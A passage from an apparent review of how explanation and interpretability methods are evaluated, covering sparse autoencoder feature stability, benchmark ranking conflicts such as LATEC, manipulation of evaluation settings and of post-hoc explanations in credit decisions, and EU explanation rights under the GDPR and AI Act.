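$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\cos\bigl(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

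where $e_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ that of feature $j$ in run $k$. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. All the runs saw the training data in the same order, as did those of Paulo and Belrose and of Lim and colleagues, so the agreement would probably be lower if the order changed too.

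To find out which features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features at random and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt GPT-2's activity and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened both results far more. These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could matter a great deal in the few cases where it is active.

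Stable and unstable features also have different labels. Among features whose labels predicted their activity reasonably well, "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, and "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable features mostly respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to how words work in a sentence.

In the same test, the share of stable features fell sharply when the autoencoders were applied to a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatically written labels could still score well in that case, so label scores can miss a failure that the stability test detects.

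### ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders shared more features across seeds than TopK ones, even with similar numbers of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their ReLU autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than their TopK ones at similar sparsity. The rows below pair designs with about equal reconstruction accuracy. JumpReLU is a ReLU variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

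| Design | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

TopK is less stable in both pairs, so its better accuracy does not fully explain the difference. But it needs fewer active features, especially in the first pair, so a reader has fewer to examine.

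Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which matched poorly between runs and lowered the average. They also tuned each design separately for consistency. Which design is more stable therefore seems to depend on the training settings and the measure.

### Two pairs of axes for one plane

Some disagreement between runs may arise because several dictionaries describe the same activity equally well. Suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane, and that for one token it is the point $(1,3)$. One autoencoder has learned the horizontal and vertical axes as its features, and reports activities of 1 and 3. Another has learned the two diagonals, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, and reports about 2.83 and 1.41. Both rebuild the point exactly:

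$$1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+3\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The features differ, but the plane is the same. (These diagonals have a cosine of 0.71 with the old axes and would just pass the 0.7 test. In three dimensions, a new axis can have a cosine of only 0.58 with each old one, and would fail.)

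If most tokens lay on the horizontal or vertical axis, the first dictionary would need only one active feature for each of them and the second would need two, so the first would give sparser representations.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial test case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was largely the same across runs. The experimenters had chosen the 20 features, so there were correct answers, but the autoencoders could not identify them. Two descriptions can therefore fit the data equally well without being equally true.

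In GPT-2, the evidence is more indirect. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as those runs' own directions did. But the shared region is much larger than a plane, and even a random direction would lie mostly inside it. The region's effective dimension, which measures how many directions the features spread over, is about 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

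A match at 0.7 could also be two different features that happen to point in similar directions. Lim and colleagues checked this for their stable features. Matched features were active on the same tokens (a typical correlation of 0.90), while the second-best candidates were not (0.03 or less). The stable features therefore seem to be the same in each run.

### Sampling error and several valid descriptions

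Repeated LIME and SHAP runs with the same settings differ because of sampling error, so averaging them gets closer to a single answer. Averaging can't do this for the plane, because no single pair of axes describes it best. Averaging the horizontal axis with the first diagonal, and the vertical axis with the second, gives a third pair, turned by 22.5 degrees, that describes the plane no better than either original pair.

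More data does not remove the disagreement either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. This plateau could arise because several descriptions are valid, or because training runs get stuck in different imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose give the second explanation for the differences between seeds.

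A ranking that penalises all disagreement between runs can therefore give a correct method a lower score. Song and colleagues show this with artificial data made from 80 known features. An autoencoder with room for 160 features found close counterparts for the known ones, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two such autoencoders was only 0.77. With 800 known features and room for only 80, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60, and the disagreement accompanied a real loss of information.

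Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability methods to identify the same mechanisms in every run. It is fair to require that every run find the same plane, but too strict to require the same axis within it. A ranking could separate the two cases by testing whether runs disagree less with more samples or data, and whether they at least agree on the subspace. This would be fairer to the method, but it wouldn't help an auditor who needs to name one feature as the reason for an output.

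Pooling features from several runs partly addresses the instability between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from several autoencoders, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had fewer unstable features. The procedure favours features that recur across runs, but it doesn't establish which features are right when the runs disagree.

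### The same dictionary can give different explanations

Explaining one output means looking at the features active on that text, and these can differ between runs even when the dictionaries are similar. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different features. In their TopK autoencoders for Pythia 160M, matched features had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.40. This means that two runs typically shared about 23 of the 40 features active on each token.

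Allowing features to have negative activity raised the index to 0.63, or about 31 shared features, but made rebuilding slightly less accurate. A more powerful encoder made the runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data. On Pythia, it lowered the index to 0.38, though it rebuilt the activity more accurately than any other design tested. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure is the remaining obstacle.

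### Small changes to the text

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an adversary could change the active features by altering a single token in a short text. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, adversarial changes left only about 20–30% of the most active features the same, while replacing one word with an ordinary synonym left 69%. A trained autoencoder adds no noise, so these differences all come from the edits to the text. Adversarial changes could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted, whereas the synonyms switched off none of those tested.

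The language model itself seemed to change little. Simple classifiers that read its internal activity could still recognise, for example, whether a request was harmful, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But each classifier detected only one broad concept, so they could have missed finer changes in the model.

Two other studies used harmless changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which TopK features stayed active. On GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed active. Rare features did so 65% of the time when the autoencoder used 32 active features per text, and 50% of the time when it used 128, although using 128 let it reconstruct the model's activity more accurately. Some of these losses may be appropriate, since a feature that tracks a particular wording should switch off when the wording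 changes. A training method designed to keep rare features active raised the rate on new texts from 47% to 56% for GPT-2, but made almost no difference for Gemma.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Features from dictionaries of 65,000 responded to 92–94% of the new texts, and features from dictionaries of a million responded to 85–87%. The true figures could well be lower, because the test left out rare features and features that needed longer context. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they found that features responded slightly more reliably when more were active at once. The two studies used different tests, and it is unclear which difference between the tests explains the conflicting results.

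None of these studies compared sparse autoencoders with LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Li and colleagues also tested different designs on different language models, so their results cannot be used to rank the designs. Tian and colleagues compared seven designs on the same two language models, though without an adversary. The results were noisy, but ReLU came last on Gemma and near the bottom on Pythia. ReLU shared the most features between seeds in two of the three comparisons, but it may be one of the least reliable designs when the text changes.

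## Large benchmarks and why their rankings disagree

Most of the studies so far compared a few methods on a few measures, and their rankings often conflict. LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, is one of the largest benchmarks and covers many more methods and measures. Its results mostly help explain why the methods are so hard to rank.

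### How LATEC ranks 17 methods

LATEC covers 17 explanation methods for computer vision, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP. Klein and colleagues ran them on flat images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. They used three datasets and three neural networks for each type of input.

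Of the 20 measures, 11 assess faithfulness, six assess robustness and three assess complexity, which is how many pixels an explanation spreads its scores over. In the VXAI review's terms, these are fidelity, continuity and parsimony. Some methods work only on some networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, measure, dataset and network. Testing each combination on 50 inputs gives 378,000 scores.

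The raw scores have different scales and no obvious meaning, so Klein and colleagues convert them into ranks:

1. For each measure, dataset and network, standardise a method's scores and take the median over the 50 inputs.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks for one type of input.
3. Rank the methods by the result, separately for each measure.
4. For each criterion, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks.

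The standard deviation adds useful information because a mean rank of 9 out of 17 could belong to a method that is mediocre on every measure or one that is first on half and last on the rest.

### Opposite ranks for robustness

The table shows robustness ranks, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), for four combinations of method and input type. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over a sample of baselines. LRP Attention combines LRP with the attention weights of a transformer, a type of neural network.

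| Method and input | Local Lipschitz | Max sensitivity | Continuity | Relative stability (three versions) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, volumes | 1 | 2 | 14 | 17, 17, 17 | 11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, images | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| LRP Attention, images | 12 | 10 | 15 | 4, 4, 4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients, images | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |

On volumes, LRP is the most robust of the 17 methods by one measure and the least robust by three others. All six measures compare the explanation of an input with explanations of altered copies of it. Local Lipschitz divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and max sensitivity records the largest change in the explanation. Continuity shifts the input sideways in steps. The relative stability measures compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's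 internal representation.

Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP does badly because it gives high scores to very few features, so its explanation can quickly change a lot in relative terms. This fits the image results, where the four methods with the most concentrated scores all rank between 1st and 6th on the first two measures and between 11th and 15th on relative stability. A map that is nearly all zeros probably changes little in absolute terms but a lot in proportion to its size, and both are valid ways to measure change.

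Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention have nearly the same mean robustness rank on images, 8.3 and 8.2, though one does best on the measures where the other does badly. Relative stability also makes up three of the six measures in the mean, even though its three versions rank the methods in almost the same order. If the mean gave equal weight to relative stability, continuity and the first two measures combined, it would be 8.6 for Integrated Gradients and 10.0 for LRP Attention.

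### No reruns and no attacks

All six robustness measures test input sensitivity. None reruns a method on an unchanged input, so none measures instability. None measures manipulability either, because the alterations are random noise or fixed shifts, not changes chosen to mislead a reader as much as possible. Responding to a checklist question about variation over random seeds, Klein and colleagues say the robustness measures already show how uncertain the explanation methods are. That can't be right for LIME and Kernel SHAP, because a change in their explanations could come from the altered input or from a new random draw.

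The random draws matter a lot because Klein and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation. They divided images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide has 196 squares, and ten samples can't determine 196 scores. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 samples, and even that was too few for their largest inputs. Both methods have a mean robustness rank of 14.5 on images, and Klein and colleagues advise against using them on complex, high-dimensional data. These ranks are poor evidence for that advice, though it may be sound. Klein and colleagues also checked whether other settings would change the results, but only for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

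Expected Gradients, their main recommendation, ranks about the middle on point clouds, with mean ranks of 8.0 and 7.5 out of 14 methods, although they describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness.

### Why faithfulness measures disagree

The faithfulness measures conflict too. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks a method received from different measures of the same criterion varied significantly less than random ranks. On images, they did so in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, averaged over the three criteria.

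Rankings disagree partly because some measures work much like the methods they evaluate. Occlusion, which masks patches of the image, ranks 3rd on region perturbation, which also alters whole patches, but 16th on pixel flipping, which alters much smaller groups of pixels. Patch size may not fully explain the difference, because one measure replaces pixels with random values and the other with black.

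*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings based on deleting or inserting features are highly sensitive to what replaces the missing features. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanations for two families of image networks, traces conflicts between published studies to inconsistent replacement values, masking thresholds and datasets. Researchers have designed some newer measures to avoid the unrealistic images that deletion creates, but in LATEC the rankings from some of these measures correlate negatively with the deletion rankings.

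How well two measures seem to agree also depends on how the cases are combined. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a measure that turns an explanation into a predictor and tests that predictor on new data. The measure's correlation with infidelity, an established measure, is 0.12 when all datasets and models are pooled, but averages 0.43 within a single dataset and model, which is the setting where a user has to choose a method.

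### Chest X-rays and the choice of explanation method

Researchers can also use stability scores to rank the networks being explained, but the choice of explanation method affects the ranking. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They first trained only the final layer of each network and then fine-tuned all the layers. They compared the explanations at epoch 8, before fine-tuning, with those at epoch 19, near the end of fine-tuning, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

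They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two explanation methods related to Grad-CAM. The overlap in the table is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. The correlation compares the full maps, including how strong the highlighting is.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
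| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3's explanations are more stable than DenseNet201's under LayerCAM but less stable under Grad-CAM++, when stability is measured by overlap. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who calls a network's explanations stable should name the explanation method.

The conclusion is reasonable, but half of the reversal, InceptionV3's lead over DenseNet201 under LayerCAM, is weak. The averages give rare diseases more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 4.2% of the test images but 53% of the score. Without tuberculosis, the weighted averages under LayerCAM are about 0.79 for DenseNet201 and 0.78 for InceptionV3, which reverses their order. Elangovan and Ting also class InceptionV3's lead as negligible, at 0.019 in their statistical comparison. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is much firmer.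 The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of method, since ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap and the highest correlation under both methods.

The experiment also doesn't measure instability as defined here, because fine-tuning changed the networks. Elangovan and Ting did not report repeated training runs. They used only two closely related methods, so their results don't show how LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients would have ranked the networks.

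They also propose a combined score that rewards average stability and penalises variation between explanation methods:

$$\text{Score}=\alpha\,\bar S-\beta\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\bar S$ is a network's mean overlap across methods, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With both weights at 1, the reported scores are 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. These scores appear to use averages without the disease weights. With the table's disease-weighted overlaps, the same formula gives 0.694 for DenseNet201 and 0.706 for InceptionV3. Which network ranks first therefore depends on whether the disease weights are applied, and the final score doesn't show whether they were.

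### Three explanations, each best by one measure

Measures can disagree even when there is no noise and no mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a faithfulness measure into three parts:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The first part, $\nu$, specifies which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original. The second, $\ell$, specifies how to judge the model's response to each one. The third, $\mathcal{A}$, specifies how to combine the judgements, for example by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and find that the measures are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means.

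They construct an example with four yes-or-no features. With all four present, the model's score is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Three explanations give the features different attributions:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
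| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity here is the attributions' average squared error in predicting the effect of removing each feature alone. Sufficiency is how much of the score disappears when only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is how much disappears when those two are removed. Each explanation comes first on one measure.

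The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features give a score of only 1 without the other two. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails needs the first explanation, while someone who wants two features that support the prediction on their own does better with the second. Collecting more data would not resolve the conflict. The example proves only that such conflicts are possible, but LATEC suggests that they are common in practice.

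Shanklin and colleagues then apply their analysis to loan refusals. A US lender that refuses an application has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 points each to short credit history and heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

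But correcting either of the two interacting factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. The Shapley rule divides responsibility for the score fairly but can be a poor guide to what the applicant should check. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement, but they recommend that evaluators publish all three parts of their measure and justify them for the intended use.

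### Changing the settings to change the winner

Evaluators can also abuse their freedom to choose settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far someone could change a faithfulness ranking using only settings common in the literature. This manipulates only the evaluation, because the model, inputs and explanation methods stay the same.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, plain gradients ranked first when the researchers replaced removed pixels with random noise, scoring 20.2 to SHAP's 23.9 and LRP's 25.2 (lower is better). When they used a blurred version of the image instead, LRP ranked first with 19.3, ahead of plain gradients at 23.0 and SHAP at 24.9.

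On a set of chest X-rays, there were settings that put each of the three methods first:

| Method | Default settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for plain gradients | Settings chosen for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradients | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
| Kernel SHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

LRP drops from first place to a distant third. Plain gradients and SHAP are much closer. Each beats the other once, by about 0.4 points, and the table gives no margin of error. Scores are comparable only within a column.

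Wickstrøm and colleagues also took one method at a time and picked the settings that gave it the best score. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, where lower is better. Part of that drop is probably arithmetic, because the scores seem to be summed over the steps in which pixels are removed, and larger steps mean fewer terms. The changes in the methods' ranking are better evidence of a problem than the size of this drop.

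Changing the settings did not always change which method came first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, plain gradients ranked first under the default settings and under all three sets of settings chosen to favour a particular method. The settings chosen to favour SHAP narrowed its gap to plain gradients from 3.8 points to 0.5.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks:

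$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the set of combinations, $M$ is the number of methods, and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under combination $a$, counting from 0 for the best. A method can then do well only if it does well under many settings, so hiding the unfavourable ones no longer helps. Over four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, SHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41, but these differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.31. Oddly, plain gradients ranked last of the three on ImageNet, although they ranked first there under all four sets of settings reported individually. This is possible with 18 combinations, but it makes the new ranking hard to accept without further checking.

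The proposal is still better than relying on one combination. But it takes much more computing time, and whoever decides which settings are reasonable still has some influence over the result. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge both problems and also concede that a method's rank depends on which other methods it is compared with.

### What a ranking should publish

Averaging over criteria is less safe than averaging over settings, because two reasonable settings test the same property, while two criteria are different properties. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore keep a separate result for each criterion. A combined score also doesn't show which criteria were never tested. For example, a mean of LATEC's three criteria would look like an overall verdict but contain no information about reruns or attackers.

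Sarpong and Commey recommend in their reporting checklist that researchers use several measures and report where these disagree. Elangovan and Ting want studies of stability to use at least two explanation methods that work differently, and regulatory filings to name the method used. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a ranking should publish at least four things:

- **Each criterion separately.** Readers need the result for every measure as well as the average. If several measures are near-copies of each other, the ranking should say so, because otherwise they quietly get extra votes.
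- **The settings.** These include the number of samples, the baseline or background data, what replaces removed features, and any weights given to classes. Evaluators should fix them before they see the ranking. Klein and colleagues did this, but they had first adjusted some measures whose scores barely distinguished the methods, which may have exaggerated the differences.
- **The spread over runs.** This means rerunning each method on the same model and input, with a new seed and, where relevant, a new background sample. LATEC's standard deviations can't take its place, because they describe disagreement between measures. The rerun figures also give a baseline for tests that change the input.
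- **The threat assumed.** An attack result means little unless readers know whether the attacker controls the input, the model or the background data, what the attacker can see, how large a change is allowed, and whether the attack was designed for the method under test.

An entry should be marked "not tested" if nobody has run the test, so that readers can tell a demonstrated weakness from a predicted one, such as LEMNA's in Warnecke and colleagues' six-criterion table.

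## Should manipulability count for more than instability?

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan usually trains the model, makes the decision, computes the explanation and writes the letter itself. The letter may mislead the applicant because the explanation method relied on an unlucky random sample, or because the bank manipulated the method to hide something. Anyone ranking explanation methods for this use has to decide how much weight to give each danger.

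### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the explanation to be as informative as possible. This is the case when engineers debug their own model and, to a large extent, when a company builds a skin-cancer detector for doctors. In an adversarial setting, the explanation provider and the recipient have opposing interests. For example, an applicant may want to show that a bank's refusal was discriminatory, while the bank would rather not help her. University admissions, hiring and bail decisions can also be adversarial.

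People ask for explanations to decide whether to trust a decision-maker or to do something about the decision, and Bordt and colleagues point out that a false explanation is useless for either purpose. People who deal with each other repeatedly have some reason to be truthful, because they lose credibility if they give bad reasons. But an applicant refused by a bank may never deal with it again and has no way to test what it told her. The bank still has some reason to be truthful because it answers to the same regulators for decades, but only if someone can detect a false explanation.

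### Choosing among explanations

The bank can get a convenient explanation without attacking anything, because it can pick the explanation method, the method's settings and background data, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so every explanation method depends on a choice of what to measure.

Their small experiments show how much this lets explanations vary. They applied four methods to the same prediction about whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave the person's age a lot of weight, while a method based on counterfactual explanations (statements of what would have to change for a different result) ranked capital gains first. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, switching SHAP's background data from one group to both moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.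 On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several counterfactual explanation programs on one refused applicant from Australian credit data. One program changed only the entry for other investments, another changed only the bank account entry, and a third changed all 14 entries, including the applicant's sex. A bank free to switch programs could cite any feature it liked in its refusal letter.

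A provider may also manipulate explanations for reasons other than hiding discrimination. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that suggests easy changes to the applicants it wants, such as a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to make large changes to their income. Every explanation could be true, and the unwanted applicants would still be less likely to reapply successfully.

One of Bordt and colleagues' experiments is weaker evidence of ambiguity. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on records of diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. Both explanations may be correct, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But the bank could also train several equally accurate models and deploy the one with the most harmless-looking explanations.

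Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. The ambiguity alone doesn't quite establish this, because a regulator could prescribe the method, settings and background data in advance. Bordt and colleagues correctly object that nobody can show one set of choices to be uniquely right, but a rule doesn't have to be uniquely right to stop a bank from choosing whichever explanation suits it. Accounting standards similarly fix one of several reasonable ways to value a company's inventory. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on such standards and, as a first step, would make providers disclose the method and settings they use.

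However, a bank that knows which method the regulator has prescribed can design its model to fool that method. The deceptive models that Slack and colleagues built worked best against the method each was designed to fool.

Bordt and colleagues' second argument is that outside examiners don't need explanations. To check whether explanations match the model, an examiner has to be able to query it, and she can then test it for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. In their words, "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." This is convincing for an examiner who is looking for discrimination across many applicants, but less convincing for a single applicant who wants to know whether a wrong entry in her file led to the refusal. She can't query the model, and she can't find this out from approval rates.

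### Models that need no separate explanation

If regulators are unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues think the only solution is to forbid black-box models and favour inherently interpretable ones, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. They expect these models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem with such models and left the question to future work.

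This expectation is reasonable. When the explanation is the model itself, the bank can't pick a different explanation, provided somebody checks that the bank uses the model it shows. The bank could still use postcode as a stand-in for race, and an applicant who sees postcode on the list may not realise why it is there.

Bordt and colleagues warn that a ban on black boxes could impede innovation. In their own German Credit test, avoiding a black box reduced accuracy only slightly. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was right for 74% of applicants, and a gradient-boosted tree model was right for 76%. The gap could be larger for a bank with millions of records.

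### What EU law requires of the bank

Bordt and colleagues wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and they found the law on explanations vague. That law has since become more definite.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The main ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed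 the result could be enough.

A counterfactual statement is easier to check than a list of attributions. If the bank writes that the applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 more income, an examiner can check the claim with one query to the model. This makes it harder for the bank to lie, although it can still choose which of many true statements to send.

If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This could let an expert examine a credit model even if the applicant never sees it.

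The case may also be a real example of a misleading explanation. The Viennese court that referred it saw clear signs that the credit assessor's information contradicted the facts, because it suggested that the woman had very good credit standing. The CJEU did not decide whether it did, and such a mismatch could be a mistake. An expert in Vienna had wanted the assessor to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after so that the woman could verify the explanation, but the CJEU's answer does not require this.

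A bank can't necessarily avoid the GDPR by buying credit scores from someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, an automated credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. Annex III includes credit scoring, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

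It is unclear when applicants can first use this right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for such systems, until 2 December 2027. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it may have little effect before then.

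A credit model already in use by December 2027 may stay outside the Act for longer, because the amended Act applies to operators of existing systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect anyway, since it overlaps with the GDPR right. The GDPR right applies now, regardless of the AI Act's dates.

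Neither Article 86 nor the CJEU's reading of the GDPR sets a standard for how stable an explanation must be or how well it must resist manipulation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it is unclear whether this covers a program that only explains a system's output. The phrase "actually applied" comes closest to setting a standard, since it in effect requires an explanation to be faithful. A manipulated explanation that names a decoy fails this requirement, and so does an unmanipulated one that names the wrong feature because of an unlucky random draw. So far, the law gives no clear reason to treat one failure as worse than the other.

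### The case for giving manipulability more weight

Manipulated errors all serve the manipulator, whereas random errors fall in all directions. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 women mainly because of their gender, and an unstable explanation method gets the main reason wrong 40% of the time. Gender is still named in 600 letters, and if some of these women complain, the pattern will probably come out. After a successful decoy attack, all 1,000 letters give the same harmless reason instead, which makes the bank's policy look consistent. Readers have little defence against such letters. The law students, for example, approved a biased bail model when its explanation left out race and gender.

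Manipulation can also be harder to detect than instability. Two SHAP runs gave Alice, the refused loan applicant, completely different reasons, so anyone who repeated the calculation would have noticed a problem. But if the bank has built its model to fool LIME, running LIME again will normally produce the same misleading explanation. The bank can also manipulate an explanation without changing its model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that biased background data can cut a sensitive feature's SHAP score by up to 90%.

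Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct manipulation, because it reduces variance but not bias. Suppose a feature's true score is 0.40. An unstable but unmanipulated method might be right on average but typically miss by 0.20 in a single run. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces that typical error to 0.04. A manipulated method that always returns a score of 0.04 misses by 0.36 no matter how many runs are averaged.

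However, the points about reruns and averaging apply to any systematic error, intentional or not. The K-Means backgrounds also gave repeatable but misleading SHAP explanations, and a bank might adopt one in good faith. The difference with manipulation is that the error appears where it benefits the bank.

### The case for giving instability more weight

Instability affects explanations from honest banks as well as dishonest ones. An applicant normally receives the result of only one run, so she doesn't benefit from errors averaging out over many runs. For the GMSC borrowers, even the leading reason often differed between two SHAP runs.

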